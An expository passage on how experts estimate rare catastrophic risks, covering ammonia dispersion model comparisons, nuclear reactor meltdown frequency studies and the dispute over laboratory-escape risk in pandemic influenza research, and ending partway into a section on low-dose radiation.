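All the teams agreed that a catastrophic rupture of the refrigerated tank belonged on the list, but they defined it differently. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank would break but the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, so that only vapour escaped through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof would break.

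In calm weather, the resulting distances to 6,200 ppm ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute this spread mainly to different definitions of the accident. They also rank the definition of the accident first among the sources of uncertainty in the calculated risk, ahead of failure data and computer models.

The definition also changes the frequency. Team 3 estimated one rupture per million years if the concrete wall held. It thought the ammonia would get past the wall in 4% of ruptures, which gives 0.04 per million years for the worse accident. Two analysts who agreed completely could each report a different one of these numbers and appear to disagree by a factor of 25. Analysts could also appear to agree because they reported the same frequency for different accidents. They would avoid both mistakes by specifying which wall breaks, how large the hole is and how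 much ammonia gets out.

### What has improved since

ASSURANCE could show how much the teams' results differed but not how accurate they were, because nobody had measured the accidents in question. A more recent exercise partly fills this gap. Between 2021 and 2024, 21 teams from North America and Europe used their models to predict the results of real ammonia releases. Gant (2025), in *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, compares 27 sets of predictions with the measurements.

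The releases came from two older series of field trials. In the Desert Tortoise trials, in Nevada in 1983, researchers released 10 to 41 tonnes of ammonia at a time and measured the gas mainly 100 and 800 metres away. The FLADIS trials, in Sweden in 1993 and 1994, were much smaller, and the furthest sensors were about 240 metres away.

With appropriate inputs, most models met the usual standards for agreement with measurements, and no type was clearly the best. Some simple methods did as well as detailed airflow simulations. But at any given distance, the predictions spread over as much as one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements.

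*Summary of results from the Jack Rabbit III international model inter-comparison exercise* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives interim figures for each model. In one Nevada trial, the sensors at 800 metres measured 8,790 ppm. The 19 predictions ranged from 569 to 17,672 ppm, and 12 were within a factor of two of the measurement. In one Swedish trial, the sensors at about 240 metres measured 70 ppm. The 20 predictions ranged from 10 to 2,030 ppm, and only seven were within a factor of two. The highest prediction came from a German method intended for hazard assessment, which errs on the side of caution.

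As in ASSURANCE, the results depended on who used the program as well as on the program itself. Four teams used versions of the same program, Phast, to predict that Swedish measurement, and their predictions ranged from 155 to 653 ppm. Gant and colleagues also describe two teams that got significantly different results from another program, HPAC. One team used only the limited information it would have in an emergency and made cautious assumptions about the rest, while the other used a fuller set of inputs.

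The organisers had learned to specify the problem more carefully. According to ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III (JRIII) Model Inter-Comparison Exercise*, they gave the teams four documents describing the inputs. The organisers wrote the later ones after teams asked about obstacles at the Swedish site and about releases of pure vapour, and after some predictions proved sensitive to the assumed shape of the vapour source.

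These results do not show how much the models have improved since ASSURANCE, because the two exercises measured different things. The newer exercise was also easier in some ways. The teams knew how much ammonia had escaped and how fast, whereas someone assessing a future accident has to estimate both. The measurements had been public for decades, so developers could already have adjusted their models to fit them. All the trials involved jets of pressurised ammonia over flat, open ground.

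They therefore provide little help with a ruptured ship's tank, where cold ammonia spills onto water. De Rosa, Giacopinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Analytical Models and CFD*, write that no readily available model accounts for all the relevant properties of refrigerated ammonia spills and their interaction with the surroundings. The new exercise also did not test estimates of how often a tank or an unloading arm fails. Field trials cannot establish those failure rates, which require records from a great many plants over many years. For the rarest accidents, those records may contain almost no cases.

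## Estimating accidents that have hardly ever happened: nuclear reactors

When engineers first tried to calculate the chance of a reactor meltdown, no large American power reactor had ever had one, so they built an estimate from failures of pumps, valves and power supplies. In 1975 they arrived at one meltdown in about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The world's power reactors have since run long enough to allow a rough check. Meltdowns have happened three to five times as often as estimated, depending on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima count as one accident or three. Experts disagree about whether this is a fair test.

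### Early guesses

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive material in it continues to decay. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and radioactive material may escape. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the first attempts to estimate how likely this was. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

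The first calculations did not help. In the mid-1960s one contractor concluded from limited operating data that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. Another estimate, which mixed data with judgment, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC did not publish either estimate.

Experts disagreed just as widely about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, estimated that it would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. General Electric, which built reactors, claimed less than once in 400 trillion. Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor in this way. A figure as low as General Electric's is plausible only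 if such faults almost never occur.

### Building a meltdown from its parts

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a full study, which took three years and involved 60 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over regulation from the AEC, published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

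Rasmussen's team analysed two plants in detail, a pressurised-water reactor at Surry in Virginia and a boiling-water reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They used event trees and fault trees, as in the storage tank example, but with thousands of possible sequences.

One important sequence at Surry began with a power cut. Records suggested that the plant would lose its outside electricity supply about 0.2 times a year. The backup system that feeds water to the steam generators would then fail 1.5 times in 10,000, and one time in five nobody would restore outside power within about an hour. Multiplying the three gives the frequency of a meltdown by this route:

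0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year, or about once in 170,000 years

The middle number already allows for the backup system being more likely to fail when outside power is lost. With outside power available, the system would fail only 0.4 times in 10,000. Without it, some of the pumps needed electricity from diesel generators, and Surry's two reactors shared one of the generators.

The sequences for Surry add up to about 6 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, and those for Peach Bottom to about 3. The United States had roughly twice as many reactors of Surry's type as of Peach Bottom's, so the weighted average was 5 per 100,000, or one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. Small pipe breaks contributed about a third of Surry's total and the largest breaks only a twentieth, although large breaks had been regulators' main concern.

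### Reactors and meteors

The executive summary gave the figure of 1 in 20,000 without a margin of error. The notes under its charts said that the probabilities of nuclear accidents could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The main text instead said that, with 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 or more people would happen once in a million years, about as often as a meteor would kill that many Americans.

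This comparison covered only people who died within about a year. Elsewhere the summary described an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year that would cause 170 cancer deaths a year. The main report estimated that such deaths would continue for about 30 years, or roughly 5,000 in total. At the same probability, it estimated less than one early death. An accident that might kill thousands would therefore not have appeared on the chart. The study did publish the cancer figures, and it noted that 17,000 people a year in the same population would die of cancer anyway, but the comparison that people remembered left out the cancer deaths.

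### What the Lewis review found

After complaints from scientists and Congress, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its members included critics and defenders of the study. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found fault with much of the study.

Their clearest example was a common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to move. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, all three fail 1 time in a million. The team had no evidence for anything in between, so it took the geometric mean of the two and got 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the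 arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the two would have been 500 times higher.

The error had less effect on the estimate for the whole shutdown system. Lewis and colleagues cited a later NRC staff analysis, based on one failed system in 659 reactor-years of experience, which implied a failure rate four to five times the study's.

Human error was harder to judge because people both cause accidents and stop them. In March 1975 a worker's mistake started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire disabled several safety systems that should have been independent. Staff saved the reactor by improvising, at one stage relying on a pump that was not meant for the job. The study gave little credit for such improvisation, which made its estimate too high. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, argues that reactor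 risk assessments in general understate the risk. It says they assume that workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows, and that plants always meet safety requirements, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year.

The fire also raised the problem of missing scenarios. Rasmussen's team had judged, without a calculation, that fires contributed little to the risk of a meltdown. After Browns Ferry, it estimated that fires would cause one meltdown in about 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the total from other causes, and concluded that its judgment still held. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced, and had the same doubt about earthquakes. Some of them thought all the unidentified scenarios together would at most multiply the estimate by a small factor. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex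 as a reactor.

Outside reviewers could have caught more of these problems, but Lewis and colleagues found the peer review inadequate. The NRC had received about 90 letters on the draft, but the report was so hard to follow that a reader could rarely trace a calculation from beginning to end. The group also blamed the wider debate, in which any comment by anyone was treated as peer review and some NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality".

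Despite all this, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They found the study's error bounds "greatly understated" but could not say by how much. They also said they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, because the study contained errors in both directions.

People drew different conclusions from this. In January 1979, a few days after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that reactors were not necessarily less safe than people had thought, but that their safety was less clear. Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that with so much uncertainty nobody could exclude the possibility that reactors were "genuinely unsafe". Both statements are consistent with the review, but they differ over who should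 bear the burden of proof.

### The industry's reply

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US utilities fund, agreed with most of the review but not with Lewis's refusal to say whether the estimate was too high or too low. EPRI concluded that the study's average frequency was most likely 12 times too high, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The finding about the error bars seems to support Lewis.

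In May 1981 *Nuclear Technology* published a firmer defence, *WASH-1400* (1981), which argued that the study's error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated". It compared the study's estimate with the record of American commercial reactors, then with that of similar reactors worldwide, and finally with that of those reactors and the US Navy's combined. It concluded that the central estimate could be at most four times too low, and that its uncertainty should grow by no more than a factor of four.

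Checking operating experience was sensible, but there was too little of it to support such a tight limit by itself. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors and about 2,000 for naval ones, whose relevance they questioned. Even 2,300 reactor-years without a meltdown would rule out, at the 95% level, only frequencies above about 1 in 770 per reactor-year, which is 26 times the study's estimate. Ruling out anything more than four times the estimate would take about 15,000 reactor-years without a meltdown.

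### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although nobody knew this until investigators got cameras and probes inside in the 1980s. Little radioactive material reached the public.

The study had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the priorities of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not reflect this. After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman called it important for licensing, new designs and inspections. In his article *The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock credits the accident with rescuing the method.

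The accident supported the study's list of scenarios but not its estimate of how often meltdowns would occur. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. If the true frequency was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was only about 2%.

### The estimate against the record

Power reactors worldwide had accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years by the end of 2024, about 5,000 of them in the United States. Three accidents in that time involved major core melting: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where a tsunami cut power to several reactors and the cores of three melted.

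| What the count includes | Number | Reactor-years | Frequency per reactor-year | Compared with the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 times as high |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times as high |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times as high |

The results are all higher than the estimate, but they are based on few accidents. If the true frequency were 1 in 20,000, we would expect the world to have had one accident by now, but there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more, and about a 22% chance of one in the United States. Five independent meltdowns would be strong evidence against the estimate, since the chance of that many would be only about 0.4%. But the three at Fukushima had a common cause, so this calculation does not apply.

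The count also depends on what qualifies as a meltdown. Some fuel melted at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including these three accidents brings the total to six, or one per 3,300 reactor-years.

### Is the comparison fair?

Downer and Ramana (2020) argue in *Empires built on sand* that the accident record discredits reactor risk assessments. They write that catastrophic accidents have been more frequent "by orders-of-magnitude" than official assessments predicted. They accept that the exact figure depends on choices such as how to count Fukushima, but consider the result damning even on conservative assumptions. They cite a 2016 analysis by Suvrat Raju, who called the assessments' results "untenable in the light of empirical data".

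That is too strong for the 1975 estimate, since the recorded accident rate is less than ten times the estimated one. It fits the claims for newer reactors better. The French manufacturer Areva told a British regulator that its EPR design would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million reactor-years, a rate 240 to 400 times lower than the worldwide record. But all the reactors that melted had much older designs, so their record cannot directly refute a claim about the EPR.

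According to Downer and Ramana, governments have treated Chernobyl and Fukushima as one-offs that reveal little about other reactors. This view has some merit, because Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones and operators changed their plants after each accident. Rasmussen's team also warned against applying its results to more than 100 American plants or for longer than five to ten years. However, excluding Chernobyl makes little difference to the estimated accident rate, because the reactor-years of other designs must be excluded too.

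The one-off argument is weak because every accident has unusual features in hindsight. If each one is excluded for that reason, no record could ever count against an estimate. The industry was also willing to use worldwide and even naval experience in 1981, when that experience seemed to favour the study.

Whether to count Fukushima as one event or three depends on the question. It counts as three when estimating how many reactors will melt, because that estimate is a frequency per reactor, and as one when testing how often accidents begin. A study that analyses reactors one at a time can miss this difference, which matters a great deal at sites with several reactors.

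### What later assessments changed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next major assessment, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Because so much depended on its credibility, the commission set up a special committee in 1989 to review the draft. Setting up this review answered one of Lewis's main complaints.

The final version of NUREG-1150 came out in 1990. For accidents that begin with failures inside the plant, it put the average frequency of core damage at about 1 in 25,000 reactor-years for Surry and 1 in 220,000 for Peach Bottom, both lower than the 1975 figures of about 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 33,000. But the estimated risk from earthquakes rose. In 1975 Rasmussen's team had estimated that earthquakes would cause a meltdown about once in 10 million reactor-years. NUREG-1150 put the frequency for Peach Bottom at either 1 in 320,000 or 1 in 13,000, depending on which of two expert panels'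 views of the earthquake hazard the analysts used. Even the lower figure is about 30 times the 1975 estimate, so Lewis and colleagues were right to doubt that earthquakes were negligible.

In 2012 the NRC published the *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses*, which re-examined Surry and Peach Bottom. It found that the accidents it modelled would develop more slowly and release less radioactive material than earlier studies had assumed, leaving more time for evacuation. It put the risk of early death from radiation at essentially zero. But it analysed selected accidents and did not produce a new estimate of the total frequency of meltdowns, so it does not show whether they are more common than the assessments suggest.

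### Can anyone verify a very low failure rate?

Downer and Ramana's second argument does not depend on how one counts past accidents. People trust engineers' claims about bridges and aircraft partly because experience constantly tests them. Nobody can test a claim of one failure in a million years this way. Confirming Areva's figure at the 95% level would take almost 5 million reactor-years without core damage, or 12,000 years for a fleet of 400 identical reactors. Until then, the claim rests on engineers' judgment that their models are complete and that their tests resemble real accidents.

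Engineers argue that they can estimate the probability of an accident without having observed one, because they can observe the individual failures that would cause it. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the probability of the accident is 1 in a million. In 10,000 trials, the first failure would happen about 100 times and the first two would coincide about once, but the chance of the full accident would be only 1%. Engineers would therefore have many opportunities to measure the failure rates and fix the causes.

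This is a good answer when the failures are independent. But a common cause can produce all three failures at once, without the warnings, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Tests of known parts also can't reveal a scenario that nobody has listed. The engineers' argument therefore supports an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which can be at least roughly checked against operating experience, much better than it supports one of 1 in a million.

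Risk assessment can make a reactor safer even when nobody can verify its estimate of the total risk. At Surry, Rasmussen's team found that two valves in a row separated the high-pressure cooling system from pipes too weak to withstand that pressure. One valve could fail without anybody noticing, and if the second then failed, radioactive material could bypass the containment building. The team calculated that testing the valves every month would make this accident about 20 times less likely. By 1978, according to Lewis and colleagues, the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it.

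## Multiplying a chain of small probabilities: laboratory escapes of pandemic viruses

A laboratory accident can start a pandemic only if a worker becomes infected and the infection spreads. In 2014 and 2015 scientists estimated the probability of both steps for research that produces influenza viruses able to pass through the air between ferrets. One side put the risk of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year (one laboratory operating for one year). The other put it below 1 in 33 billion. The estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, although both start from the same accident records. Most of the gap arises because the scientist who made the lower estimate multiplied the effects of safeguards together as if they were independent.

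### Two calculations from the same records

Virologists use ferrets to study how bird influenza might become a human pandemic. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam, led one of the two studies that started the dispute over this work. Supporters hoped it would help them recognise dangerous viruses in nature, while critics feared that a worker would carry a virus out of the laboratory. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work and ordered a risk assessment.

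Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause. They used American records from 2004 to 2010 for laboratories that handle tightly regulated pathogens. Four people had caught infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, in about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Drawing on published simulations and simple models, they put the chance that one infection would spread around the world at 5% to 60%.

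They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, and reported a toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The 2 million looks like an error, because their inputs give about 17 million. Their lowest expected toll, 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, also fits 17 million rather than 2 million.

Fouchier replied in January 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that these records did not reflect the extra precautions at Erasmus MC. He estimated one infection per 10 million person-years, which is one per million laboratory-years because ten people had access.

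| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected, per laboratory-year | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 |
| The infection spreads | 0.05 to 0.6 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |
| Both, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 830 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

Fouchier's research depended on the outcome. He disclosed funding from the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a patent on a method used in influenza research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, also had NIH funding, and had already publicly opposed the experiments in Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*. Thomas Inglesby worked at a centre for health security, which studies such dangers.

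### Eight reductions

Fouchier's estimate is lower for eight reasons, one of which, the size of his laboratory, he did not list as a safeguard.

| Reason | Lowers the estimate by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| He counts only infections with viruses | 4 | Records, which show no cases |
| Ten people have access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Records |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
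| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | Studies of influenza vaccines |
| Antiviral treatment prevents infection | 5 | Studies of influenza patients and contacts |
| Vaccination and treatment reduce the virus an infected worker sheds | 100 | Assumption, citing studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Assumption, from a count of contacts |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | 2 | Judgment, from ferret experiments |

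The factors based on records or measured effects of vaccines and drugs multiply to about 200, while those based on assumptions or the judgment about transmission multiply to 200,000.

Even the factor of four for viruses is doubtful. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier took the rate to be below 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that zero cases do not justify this limit. At the 95% level, zero cases in 2,044 years are compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is close to the 0.2% they had used. The true limit is higher, because the 2,044 years include laboratories that handled only bacteria or worked at other safety levels.

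Fouchier wrote that the benefit of the cabinets, equipment and training was unknown, and assumed it was at least tenfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that these precautions deserved some credit but called the number arbitrary. Fouchier accepted in a later letter, *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, that the number needed more analysis.

Vaccination and antiviral drugs appear at both stages, first to prevent the infection and then to make an infected worker less contagious. Counting them at both stages can be valid, since a vaccine can block some infections and make the rest milder. But Lipsitch and Inglesby thought contagiousness was more likely to fall by a factor of five to eight than by a factor of 100, and only if somebody detects the infection early and the drug works on the altered virus. They also found that Fouchier double counts in another way.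 Many of the laboratories in the accident records already used vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% partly reflects those protections before Fouchier lowers it to account for them.

To estimate the quarantine factor, Fouchier reasoned that an adult normally meets about 100 people in five days, while a quarantined worker would expose at most one, a partner. But a partner at home is much more likely to catch influenza than the average person among those 100, and can then pass it on.

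### When nobody notices the exposure

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each safeguard works equally well after the others have failed. Suppose a vaccine protects 65% of workers completely and does nothing for the other 35%. Then every infected worker is among the 35%, so the vaccine cannot make any of them less contagious.

Treatment and quarantine share a more serious weakness, because both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, much as the storage tank's alarm and valve both depended on one sensor. One published simulation put the chance that an escape would go undetected at 5% to 15%. Suppose one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, and those workers get no drug and no quarantine. Suppose also that the vaccine makes them 1.7 times less contagious, Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess for a well-matched vaccine. With Fouchier's other numbers unchanged, the highest estimate rises from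 1 in 33 billion to about 1 in 11 million per laboratory-year.

One shared dependence therefore raises the risk about 3,000-fold. The result is still about 14,000 times lower than the critics' highest estimate. Most of the remaining gap depends on how often workers become infected and how many of those infections are detected.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected more generally that a very low estimate has to allow for the chance that its model is wrong. If there is 1 chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's model is wrong and the critics' lowest figure is right, the risk is at least 1 in 10 million, more than 3,000 times his highest estimate of 1 in 33 billion. Believing that estimate requires almost complete confidence in every assumption in the chain.

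### Do accidents elsewhere count?

In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three accidents, one each with anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and bird influenza. Each time, staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment, believing it was harmless. Fouchier replied that none of the accidents had led to an infection, so he did not see how they affected his calculation.

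He was right that they add nothing to the count of infections, but they reveal a scenario that his calculation leaves out, in which the exposed person works in another laboratory, without the vaccine or the airtight cabinet, and does not know that anything is wrong. His reductions do not apply to that person. An assessor would need to estimate the probability of this route separately and add it to the total, and that probability could easily exceed 1 in 33 billion.

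Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Laboratories often fail to report infections, so the true rate is probably higher than the recorded one. Fouchier answered that old records from other laboratories, working on other pathogens, are weak evidence about his own. Both positions are reasonable, but if only accidents in nearly identical laboratories count, there will rarely be enough to test an estimate.

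The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 closely resembled strains from around 1950, so many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Fouchier wrote that nobody knows what happened, and that researchers at the time worked with little containment and tested live strains on people. This is a good reason not to use 1977 to estimate how often workers in a modern laboratory become infected. But he also wrote that a century of influenza research had produced no recorded release, and that claim depends on leaving 1977 out. If the strain did come from research, it is evidence that an influenza virus can spread worldwide after such a release.

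### One laboratory or thirty

Klotz, in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, objected that Fouchier had considered only one laboratory. Lynn Klotz worked at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, and had argued for restricting this research since 2012. If p is the yearly chance that an infection escapes from one laboratory, the chance of at least one escape from n laboratories in y years is:

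1 − (1 − p)ⁿʸ

For 30 laboratories over ten years, the CDC-based rate of 0.2% gives a 45% chance. A rate ten times lower gives 5.8%, and Fouchier's rate gives 0.03%.

Klotz argued that even 0.03% was too high, because it implied 4,200 expected deaths. He assumed a 10% chance that an escape would cause a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. He used Fouchier's estimate for infection but not the one for spread. With Fouchier's highest figure for spread, the expected toll for all 30 laboratories over the decade is about one death.

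Fouchier replied that just over a handful of laboratories did this work, all with rigorous precautions. With six laboratories, the 45% falls to 11%. The number of laboratories matters, but far less than the dispute over safeguards. The number to use depends on who is deciding, because a hospital board that oversees one laboratory can consider that laboratory alone, while a government that funds the whole field has to add up the risk from every laboratory.

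Fouchier also argued that nature is far more likely to produce the next pandemic, since one has occurred about every 30 years, which is a chance of about 3.3% per year. Using Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, six laboratories would add between 0.06% and 0.6% per year, and 30 would add between 0.3% and 3%. The natural risk is larger in every case, by about 55 times in the lowest case but by about 11 times or less in the others.

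### Risk and benefit share an assumption

Fouchier thought the critics' death tolls were unrealistic. He argued that the 60% death rate came from confirmed human cases of bird influenza, which miss people with mild illness, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence that many mild cases had been missed. They also noted that Fouchier had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

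Their better argument was that doubt about whether results in ferrets apply to people reduces the benefits of the research as well as the risk. Fouchier cannot use that doubt to dismiss the risk while claiming the full benefit for public health. If only one in four viruses that spread between ferrets would be dangerous to people, the risk from the research would fall by a factor of four. But health officials who used the results to identify threatening viruses in nature would be wrong three times out of four.

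### What the official assessment could settle

Daniel Rozell worked outside virology, in a department of technology and society at Stony Brook University. Before the government's assessment was ready, he predicted in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* that it would not end the dispute. He thought a single assessment might be most useful for giving everyone the same units, because some estimates were per worker and others per laboratory.

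No calculation would resolve some of the other disagreements. Both sides accepted that scientists could not reliably predict a virus's behaviour from its genes. Critics concluded that the experiments had little practical value, while supporters concluded that scientists needed to do more of them. Rozell suggested working on safer experiments instead, such as those with less dangerous viruses, because both sides could support them without agreeing on the risk.

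NIH gave the $1.1 million contract to Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) describe the assessment their firm completed in 2016. NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but the data were so poor that the firm could estimate only how much riskier it was to work with altered viruses than with unaltered ones. The firm therefore could not determine whether Fouchier or his critics were closer to the truth.

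The firm found that human error was the largest part of the risk. In the scenarios for airborne releases, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. Yet the firm found only one set of error rates measured in biological workplaces, from a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. It borrowed most of the others from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had.

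Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national database of accidents and near misses, like the one for aviation, and about $5 million a year for biosafety research. Their firm might have benefited from such spending, but the gaps they describe also kept Fouchier and his critics from settling their dispute. They considered a serious accident extremely unlikely under existing precautions but admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the probability.

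### US policy since May 2025

A new oversight policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The order also told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, more than a year later. It bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, and that could also have "significant negative societal consequences". An independent board will review borderline projects. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and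 the review system are in place.

Researchers have to submit a risk-benefit assessment for borderline projects, so the old dispute could recur in each application. People who accept Fouchier's reductions and people who reject them could reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, as the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It would prefer that the government fund safer facilities and training.

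### The origin of COVID-19

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which accompanied the executive order on gain-of-function research, stated that laboratory incidents "likely caused" both COVID-19 and the 1977 influenza. Fierce Biotech's headline, *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*, called the COVID-19 claim unsupported.

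The origin of the virus is still disputed. Huxiu notes that some people think researchers may have engineered it, while others think the evidence points to spread from wild or farmed animals. In 2023, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin, while several other US intelligence agencies favoured a natural one. In January 2025, the CIA also came to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence.

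People disagree about this partly because they start with different beliefs about how often laboratories have accidents. Somebody who expects an escape every few decades will need much less evidence to accept one than somebody who thinks an escape almost impossible. Neither side's figures from 2015 apply directly to Wuhan, where the laboratories, viruses and precautions were different. Better evidence about the first cases and the laboratories' work could still reduce the disagreement, but in June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization reported that China had not provided much of the information the group had requested. The group thought the available evidence favoured an animal origin but did not rule out a laboratory accident.

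## Estimating death tolls from indirect evidence: low-dose radiation and nuclear war

Experts can agree that an event happened, or how it could happen, and still disagree about how many people it killed or would kill. Most predictions of cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident lie between 4,000 and 40,000. They differ mainly because they count different people, although most of the deaths in the larger predictions depend on an unproven assumption about the effects of tiny doses of radiation. Nobody can check the predictions by counting deaths, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. Estimates for nuclear war differ even more. One group of climate scientists calculated that smoke from a war between India and Pakistan could leave 255 million people without food, while a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that the smoke would barely cool the planet. The two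 groups disagree mainly about how high the soot would rise.

### From dose to deaths

Specialists measure radiation doses in sieverts (Sv) or millisieverts (mSv). A chest CT scan gives about 6 mSv. Studies of survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan show that doses above roughly 100 mSv raise the risk of cancer. For lower doses, regulators usually extrapolate from the high-dose data with the linear no-threshold model, in which the added risk falls in a straight line to zero at zero dose. Halving the dose therefore halves the added risk, and any dose above zero carries some.

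The conventional slope of the line is about 5% per sievert. If 1,000 people each receive 100 mSv, about five will die of cancer as a result, on top of the more than 200 who would have died of it anyway. The epidemiologist Amy Berrington gives these figures in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at risk of cancer death*.

Several other models fit the high-dose data. In a threshold model, doses below some level do no harm because cells repair the damage. In a hormesis model, small doses are beneficial. The line could also curve, so that small doses do either less or more harm than the straight line predicts.

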